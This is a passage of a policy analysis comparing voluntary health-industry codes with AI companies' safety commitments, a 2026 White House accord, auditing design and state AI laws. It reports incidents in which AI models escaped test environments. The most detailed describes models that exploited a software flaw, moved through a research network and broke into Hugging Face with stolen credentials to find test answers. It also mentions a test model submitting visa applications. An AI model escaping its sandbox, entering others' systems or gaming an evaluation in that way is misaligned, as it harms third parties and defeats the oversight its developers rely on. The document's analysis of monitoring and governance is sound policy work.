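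The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord, and neither did any developer outside the United States. Amazon and Microsoft still have the safety frameworks they published after Seoul, but they can compete with the six signatories without paying for the new audits.

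The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with an internal audit department, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. The accord addresses weak governance, which explained much of the shortfall that Stelling and colleagues found in the safety frameworks.

### The summer before the accord

Revell's *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped containment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that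 the Australian government learned of it only in September.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The accord's design suits this kind of failure quite well, because a board committee that heard directly from an internal safety team might have learned of warnings that executives had set aside, though it would still have had to act on them.

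Amodei had already called for slower frontier development in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). By 11 September, OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026).

Congress could not agree on a law. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Trump opposed legislation and had already issued an order in June that set up voluntary testing before release. Companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that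 the order gave the government no authority to block a launch.

### Does the timing fit pre-emption?

Pontius inferred the cigarette makers' motives partly from the timing and omissions of their code, and the accord looks similar in both respects. The AI companies signed while public alarm was high and lawmakers were debating mandatory rules. The accord also lacks what only a law could supply, such as a public authority with the power to stop a release.

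Cigarette makers wanted Congress to hold back a regulator, whereas OpenAI called for binding rules less than three weeks before it signed, and Amodei proposed a law for all frontier developers two months afterwards. This is evidence against the simple explanation that companies signed to pre-empt regulation, but only for two of the six. A company also risks little by asking for a law that the president opposes and Congress can't agree on, and one that wants some law may still fight a strict one.

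The administration fits the pattern better than these two companies do. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord gives officials an answer when lawmakers ask what the government is doing about rogue agents, so it could delay a law even if some of the companies sincerely want one.

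Congress was deadlocked before anyone signed the accord, so its failure to pass a law in 2027 would not by itself show that the accord was responsible. Better evidence would be lawmakers or companies citing the accord as a reason to reject a particular bill. Lawmakers from tobacco states used the cigarette code similarly in 1965.

The signatories present the accord as a first step. "This is a start," Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters, adding that the companies would do other things later. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety, and said developers were "moving together as one". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them whether or not that happens. The Biden White House also called its commitments a first step, and followed them with an executive order. Trump has given no sign of wanting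 to do the same.

Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that AI models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. Government inspectors would indeed need rare skills and deep access, but so would the external auditors the accord depends on.

### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but the administration's AI task force has since set some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility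 will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company is to do. Outsiders will be able to check some of these steps much more easily than others:

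| Deadline | What each company is to do | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
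| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The dates are a real improvement because they make it possible to tell when a company is late. They also let a journalist ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. But the promise about the board meeting is almost impossible to break, because a company that doesn't hold the meeting can still say that it aimed to.

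The order of the steps is slightly odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards in place. An auditor who arrives early could push for stricter standards, but the company could also write standards it already knows it will pass.

A company could meet every deadline in the accord without changing how it trains or releases a model. It could move three of its safety staff to a new team, hire a firm to audit one model's hacking controls, and announce a roadmap that ends in 2029. In January it could adopt its existing practices as its minimum standards and have a committee of directors meet for an hour.

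Four things that would rule out such minimal compliance are still missing:

- No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out.
- The companies have no common standard for the auditors to apply. The regular meetings may produce one, but the companies would then be writing the test they have to pass.
- The board committee receives the auditors' reports, but the companies have not promised to show them to the public or the task force.
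- A company pays no penalty if it misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes, or if it fails an audit.

The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Nestlé likewise chose and paid for its own audit commission.

The schedule will probably require more changes at some companies than at others. Anthropic already publishes a safety roadmap, and an outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether it followed its own procedures, so it could meet two of the December deadlines with little new work.

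### The six questions, in 2023 and 2026

| Question | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Officials, in consultation with executives | The administration and the companies, which also set their own standards for controls |
| What does it leave out? | Models used only internally, and any duty to stop a release | Any duty to stop a release or a training run |
| Who looks for breaches? | Nobody in particular | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
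| Who rules on them? | Nobody | A committee of the company's own board |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation only | Reputation only |
| Does a law stand behind it? | No, but the White House planned binding rules | No, and the president opposes legislation |

The most valuable addition may be that the controls apply during training. The 2023 red-teaming promise would not have covered a model that broke out of a test environment before it went on sale. Several of the summer's incidents began in test environments.

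The accord also makes the board committee responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems its auditors find. The 2023 promises included no such duty. But the company may keep selling or training the model while it works on these problems, and it has no deadline.

In other ways the accord covers less than the 2023 promises did. None of its four layers covers the promises to publish reports on major new models, label AI-generated images or study discrimination. The companies did not withdraw those promises, but they have not assigned anyone to audit them.

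It is less clear how much the auditors will deter anyone, because the only likely penalty is bad publicity. If an auditor finds a serious failure and tells only the board, the company's reputation doesn't suffer. Journalists can report a missed deadline much more easily than a confidential audit, so companies have a stronger incentive to hire an auditor than to do well in the audit. The accord also refers to an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator might test how dangerous a model is without checking whether the company followed its own rules.

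Existing laws can still make an incident expensive. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company violated a computer fraud law. But such a lawsuit requires that someone was harmed, and a company that only skipped its audit would probably have no obvious victim to sue it.

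Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that Trump did not name the FTC, which used its legal powers to obtain alcohol companies' audience data. The task force may come to play a role similar to the FTC's, since it has already set dates and asked for reports of incidents, but the companies' commitments under the accord are still voluntary.

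### Supporters and critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Newsweek replied that morality is a poor way to regulate such a powerful technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of its coverage. The promise binds executives rather than models, so Newsweek's doubts about corporate morality are more relevant than its argument that AI can't understand morality. But the accord need not depend on executives' morality if outsiders can see who has kept the promise.

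*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the provisions on external auditors, but it is accurate about the pace of development. The accord does not require a slowdown, although several of the people at the White House had just asked for one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. That seems a reasonable judgement of the design, especially compared with 2023.

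Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the American public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. "Only" is probably too strong, since publicity and outside monitoring have sometimes changed companies' conduct without a new law. But his point about the race is hard to dispute, because although the accord gives all six companies the same checks to pay for, a company that falls behind still has a strong reason to rush its tests, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did before the Hugging Face hack.

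## What the cases share and how far the health record applies to AI

Three of the four health codes gave someone the job of ruling on breaches. None of the three sets of AI commitments gave that job to anyone outside the companies:

| Case | Who wrote it | What it leaves out | Who looks for breaches | Who rules on them | What a breach costs | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant formula, 1981 | WHO's member states, after consulting companies | Milks for older children, as companies read it | Governments in principle, campaigners in practice | Nobody, unless a national law names someone | Reputation, and fines in some countries | At least in part in 146 countries |
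| US cigarettes, 1964 | The companies | Health warnings | An administrator, before release | The administrator | Up to $100,000 on paper | None |
| US alcohol | Trade associations | The total number of young viewers | Complainants, companies' own audits, researchers | Trade association panels | Withdrawal of the advertisement | None, but the FTC can demand data |
| UK medicines | The trade association | No major form of promotion | Mostly complainants | A panel, then an appeal board with an independent majority | Small charges, publicity, rarely suspension | Yes |
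| White House, 2023 | Officials, in consultation with executives | Internal models, any duty to stop a release | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Reputation | None at the time |
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | Often a clear duty to stop | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer | The company | Reputation | Partly, in California |
| White House accord, 2026 | The administration and the companies | Any duty to stop training or release | An internal team and a hired auditor | A committee of the company's board | Reputation | None |

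The health record suggests five predictions about the AI commitments. Some of them rest on firmer evidence than others.

### Companies adopt codes when a law threatens

American cigarette makers announced their code while the FTC was considering a costly rule, and Indian cigarette makers promoted one when the health ministry drafted an advertising ban. The threat of regulation explains the infant formula case less well, because a boycott did more than any bill to change Nestlé's position. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies joined the 33/50 programme, an American government scheme for voluntary cuts in toxic pollution, partly because of government enforcement and partly to deter boycotts.

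The timing of the two White House agreements fits the prediction. Politicians were discussing binding rules both times, although in September 2026 a law was far from passing.

The safety frameworks of early 2025 are weaker evidence, because companies may have published them to meet the Seoul deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists seven companies that published or updated something around the Paris summit.

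Accidents make this prediction hard to test because they alarm companies and legislators at the same time. It would be wrong if companies made more demanding promises when no law was likely. For example, if Congress stays deadlocked in 2027 and the six signatories still set a deadline for completing audits and agree to publish them, fear of legislation would be a poor explanation.

### Company rules are narrower than the standard they cite

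Nestlé endorsed the WHO code and wrote a policy that left out some products and countries. AI companies have done something similar with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. Most of their frameworks have no clear policy of halting development, and Meta's adds a "uniquely enable" condition that is not in the Seoul text.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies would respond together if prevention failed. The paper's explanation is that a company that prepares for a joint response bears the cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. If this is right, companies will tend to leave out the measures that mainly protect other people.

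Some company rules are broader than the promises behind them. Anthropic's risk reports cover models it has not released, whereas the 2023 promise on red-teaming covered only major public releases.

The minimum standards that the accord's signatories must adopt by 31 January 2027 will be a poor test of the prediction, because the accord is so brief that a company could hardly write anything narrower. The Seoul text is a better basis for comparison. The prediction would be wrong if most signatories' next frameworks kept that text's promise to stop without adding an exception for competition.

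### Enforcement weakens first

There is less evidence from health on this point. Cigarette companies dismantled their code's enforcement but kept its text, and the global tobacco code of 2001 appeared without the independent audit that its drafters had planned. After 2009, Britain's PMCPA stopped taking informal action on advertisements it found through its own monitoring. But American distillers weakened an actual rule in 1996 by ending their ban on broadcast advertising, and the British medicines code gained a separate enforcement body 35 years after it began.

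AI companies have mostly added checks and removed consequences. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause but introduced outside review of some risk reports, and the accord's signatories promised to hire auditors. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection (p) may be rising while the penalty (F) remains zero. Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its description of oversight vaguer.

Researchers could test the prediction by comparing each new framework with the previous version and counting changes to technical safeguards separately from changes to checks and consequences. If companies usually loosen the safeguards first and leave auditors' access unchanged, enforcement is not the weak point in AI that it was in tobacco.

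### Conduct shifts to whatever the rules leave out

More than half of the breaches in ATNI's formula study involved growing-up milks, which many company policies do not cover. In Lebanon, tobacco companies moved into sponsorship, which their voluntary code did not restrict. The obvious counterpart in AI is work on models before release, during which several of the summer 2026 incidents began.

That is evidence of a gap in the rules, but not that developers have shifted work into it. They were testing models internally long before 2023, and nobody has shown that they do more of it because of the promises. The accord also extends controls to training, so the companies have agreed to narrow the gap. Risky work could still move to developers that did not sign, including Amazon and Microsoft, but there is no evidence of this yet.

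Two figures would help test the prediction: how long employees use a model before the public gets it, and how much computing power a company devotes to unreleased models. If neither rose as the rules on releases became stricter, the prediction would fail. Only the companies have these figures, but their auditors could ask for them.

### Reported compliance can rise while harm does too

American alcohol companies almost always followed their placement rule in the 2000s, yet young people saw far more of the companies' television advertising at the end of the decade than at the beginning. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on the 2023 commitments, but models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

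The two companies also build some of the most capable agents, so their models have more opportunity to do this. Nobody has repeated the scoring since the end of 2024, so it is unclear whether compliance has risen. The count of incidents is also weak evidence of change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI had no widely used reporting system like those in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. A supporter of a federal database told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that officials usually learn about AI failures from the media. Better reporting would raise the number of known incidents even if the systems were becoming safer.

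The prediction is only that harm *can* rise, so almost nothing could refute it. A bolder version is that compliance scores are unrelated to the number of serious incidents per hour of work by AI agents. It would be wrong if high-scoring companies consistently had fewer incidents per hour.

### Why the health record is weak evidence

Researchers did not pick these industries at random. Codes tend to appear where the public already distrusts an industry, as Nash observed, so members might have behaved even worse without a code. The infant formula, tobacco, alcohol and medicine industries have also had unusually persistent critics. A code that everyone followed would attract few researchers and no lawsuits, so it would be less likely to appear in the record.

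Undetected breaches bias the record in the opposite direction by making codes look more effective than they are. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. An early study credited the 33/50 programme with large cuts in pollution, but Innes and Sam note that later researchers thought the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in industries with few companies, almost all usually join a programme together, which leaves no others to compare them with. The six AI companies likewise signed the accord on the same day.

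### What Responsible Care did for pollution and accidents

Responsible Care is one of the few codes that researchers could test properly, because only some American chemical companies joined it. King and Lenox found that members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. But firms chose whether to join, and those that expected to struggle with pollution may have been the most eager to get help.

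Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local politics might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then becomes cheaper for Dow, so it is more likely to join and bring its Louisiana plant under the code, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the code works, the Louisiana plant should end up cleaner than a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join. The method assumes that a cleaner process in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

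The published version of the study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, during a period when pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year. An earlier version found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee in some models and no clear change in others, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither version found that the code made members' plants cleaner on average.

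The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66, or about 15% of the same baseline. Even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

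The most likely explanation for the contrast is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop its production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A code without penalties can spread safety practices that companies already have reason to want, but it is much less effective when the benefits go to other people.

Outside checks made little measurable difference. From 2005 the trade association required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though accidents are so rare that a study could easily miss a modest improvement.

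When King and Lenox studied the code, it prescribed management practices rather than emission levels. If certifiers applied the same kind of standard, a plant with excellent procedures could pass without reducing its pollution. The accord's auditors will have the same problem if they check companies only against procedural standards.

The code did seem to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. They also suggested that the code may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which could explain why non-members began to improve faster after 1990. If so, comparing members with non-members understates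 what the code achieved.

### Where AI companies differ

Violations inside AI companies are probably harder to detect than the health record suggests, because outsiders cannot watch a training run or try a model that only employees use, whereas anyone can photograph an infant formula label. King and Lenox relied on compulsory emissions reports, and thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Released models are easier to check than sales visits to doctors, since a researcher can ask a chatbot thousands of questions but cannot sit in on thousands of visits.

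Harm from cigarettes and alcohol builds up over years, and epidemiologists can count it. The gravest harms feared from AI may have no precedent, so nobody can calibrate a safety rule against past cases. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI abilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in drug trials or aircraft certification.

A single breach can also matter much more. If companies make n independent decisions and break their rules in a share b of them, the chance of at least one breach is

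1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

Suppose six companies each make ten dangerous decisions a year and follow their rules 99% of the time. The chance that at least one decision breaks the rules in a given year is about 45%. That compliance rate would be excellent for an advertising code, but it could be far too low where one breach might cause a catastrophe.

This problem persists even when developers have good intentions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the more developers decide independently whether a model is safe to release, the more likely one of them is to make a disastrous mistake.

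AI companies have a stronger incentive to keep some of their promises than formula companies do. A formula company that breaks the code usually sells more formula, whereas an AI company whose agent hacks a stranger faces lawsuits and worries its customers. The accident results from Responsible Care suggest that AI companies will keep some safety promises for this reason, particularly promises about agents that disobey their users. They have less reason to keep promises that mostly protect outsiders, such as promises about biological weapons.

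A company that fears accidents may still fear them too little, because damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything it owns and it may expect the government to rescue an industry that officials consider essential. RAND, which examined seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, notes that competition raises doubts about whether AI companies can regulate their own security. It also warns that overly strict rules could hurt small firms and slow innovation.

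Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more hopeful about private rules. They argue that voluntary standards, written in an open process with many kinds of participants, are the most promising option when ideal regulation is out of reach, and cite the success of standards in earlier digital technology. But a device that doesn't follow a networking standard cannot connect to other devices, so its maker loses sales at once, whereas customers may be satisfied with a model that doesn't meet a safety standard. The accord's signatories also plan to set standards in meetings with each other rather than through the open process that Mueller and Yoo recommend.

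The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. Six companies signed the accord, while Responsible Care had about 160 participants in the study's last year. AI companies also employ many people who understand the dangers and can object internally. But in a small group, one company that relaxes its rules can quickly give the rest an excuse to do the same.

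### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation provide the strongest evidence that voluntary safety programmes can work. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from each industry and conclude that such programmes could play an important part in AI. They make five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators, so they do not expect companies to manage alone.

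American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential panel had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country has had no nuclear accident since. The chairman of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

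INPO sends its own staff and experts from other utilities into each plant. Members help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO gives each plant a grade and can take an unresolved problem to the company's board. Some members resisted during the first five years, and a review by senior executives left INPO with more authority.

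Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. He doesn't list the regulator's power, which other accounts treat as essential. King and Lenox quote a description of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, reports that INPO once forced out two top executives at a utility by passing damaging information to the commission. A utility must also belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

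INPO keeps its reports confidential, and the accord's signatories may do the same with their audits. INPO can still put pressure on plants because its results can reach an insurer that sets premiums and a regulator that can close a plant. Under the accord, nobody outside the company with similar power receives the audit results.

Frontier AI has only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition in nuclear power | Frontier AI |
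|---|---|
| An accident at one company can ruin the others | Partly: the incidents of 2026 raised alarm about all developers |
| A regulator can shut down a plant | No: the accord creates no such power |
| One body inspects every company | No: each company hires its own auditor |
| Companies need membership to get insurance | No |
| Companies compete little on price | No: they compete on price and speed |
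| Safer operation is also more productive | Partly: customers want reliable agents, but testing delays releases |

The last condition helped INPO a great deal. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the nuclear industry's safety record, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the classic account of INPO as a success. Its title refers to companies whose survival depends on each other's safety. The utilities learned that they were in this position from an accident, although they already carried liability insurance. AI companies could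 in principle act before an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning, but says it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

It is not yet clear whether new companies will accept INPO's model. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, many of them startups, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Others may join later, but an adviser to one said it was too early to commit before the regulator had explained its own oversight. The commission plans fewer inspections and justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Even a successful voluntary programme can therefore be used to justify weakening the regulation that helped it succeed.

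American pilots can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, aviation's best-known voluntary programme. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* explains that the system keeps individual reports confidential but opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. Other pilots can then learn from a near-accident without knowing who was involved. AI developers could share lessons in the same way, and the White House task force has already told them to report incidents.

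Pilots also have a reason to report unintentional violations because doing so can generally spare them a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no penalty, so the government has nothing to waive in return for a report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that, besides voluntary reports, aviation's safety system includes mandatory reporting and the exchange of information between companies and authorities.

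## Monitoring, sanctions and law for AI commitments

A utility that ignored INPO risked trouble with its regulator and its insurer. AI companies that ignore their own safety frameworks now face legal risk, because a few governments have passed laws that refer to those frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG, as do the first parts of an Illinois law. The European Union's AI Act covers the same developers.

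### How a published promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Suppose a company writes that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Before 2026, the company risked only bad publicity if it skipped the test. Now the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

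Under SB 53, a company must keep a promise only while it remains in the company's framework, and the company may rewrite that framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the withdrawal. The law also gives companies a mild incentive to write vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could break.

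According to IAPP, New York's governor and legislature amended RAISE to bring it close to SB 53, but some differences remain. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's regulators can write detailed rules. California relies on recommendations to its legislature, so SB 53 may go out of date sooner.

The European approach is closer to Britain's medicines code. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way of doing this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and to report on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

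Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which differ from the European one most of all in their fines:

| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Compulsory yearly audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
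| Illinois | 72 hours | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | No, though the code calls for outside evaluators in some cases | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Rules that a company can fail

Alcohol companies could read some of their rules so loosely that almost no advertisement broke them. To avoid this, an AI company's promise has to name a test, a result and a consequence. For example, the company could promise not to release a model that raises success at a laboratory task by more than ten percentage points in a trial with 100 novices. If it promised only to take "appropriate action" when a model gives attackers "meaningful" help, no test result would clearly require it to act.

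None of the state laws sets thresholds like this for models, but they do define a catastrophe. In California and Illinois, it is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Hugging Face hack, described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, showed that a precise rule can still fail to cover the danger. OpenAI had turned off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading software, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test.

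SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Illinois uses a similar definition, so its 72-hour deadline might not have applied either. When a company has to report, it tells the state rather than the public. A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not the company had released the model.

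### Choosing and paying the auditor

Sweden's medicines examiner opened 430 cases by checking advertisements without waiting for complaints, while Britain's authority opened two this way over the same nine years. In AI, active monitoring would mean that an outsider chooses which training runs, test results and security logs to inspect. California's SB 53 does not provide for such an inspector. According to Lawfare, the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits.

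California's governor then asked a group of experts for advice, and their *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify". It argued that "transparency alone is insufficient" because cigarette companies had distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available, in a passage quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53 passed without an audit requirement anyway, and Illinois became the first state to add one.

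Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient.

The freedom to choose can matter a great deal. Suppose five auditors are available, and each has an independent 80% chance of failing a careless company. If someone else assigns the auditor, the company has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can find out in advance how each would rule, it needs only one of the five to pass it, and the chance of that is

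1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

In its June 2026 framework for legislation, Anthropic proposed a remedy that, according to The Decoder, would bar evaluators from having financial ties to developers and use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". The company's later draft bill seems weaker on this point. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund, would separate an evaluator's income from the company it inspects.

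The Illinois auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits are a sensible defence against theft, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. They could notice that a company never ran a test, which an auditor who reads the final report might miss. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

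Requiring an independent auditor leaves two problems. First, Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers lack experience with formal audits. Second, the Illinois audit checks whether a company has complied with the law and has good internal controls, not how dangerous its models are. The same limitation may explain why certification made so little measurable difference to Responsible Care. An audit would be more useful if the auditor repeated a sample of the company's safety tests.

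### Publishing the verdict without the secrets

Britain's medicines authority publishes a report on every completed case, which gives its rulings most of their force. AI auditors can't publish everything they see, because a description of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards against biological weapons could help others do the same, and details of a company's security could help a thief.

Illinois requires the company to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why. But the company makes the redactions itself, and state officials receive the redacted copy too. That version doesn't give the auditor the power to veto redactions that make the results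 look better.

The report could instead have two parts. In the public part, the auditor would list every requirement with a verdict of met, failed or not tested, the date of each failure, and whether the company had fixed it. An annex for the regulator would contain the prompts, code flaws and laboratory details. A reader could then learn that a company had failed its biological weapons test twice without learning how to repeat the failure. The auditor should also have to sign the public part to confirm that omitting these details has not changed the conclusion.

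### How much changes before a ruling

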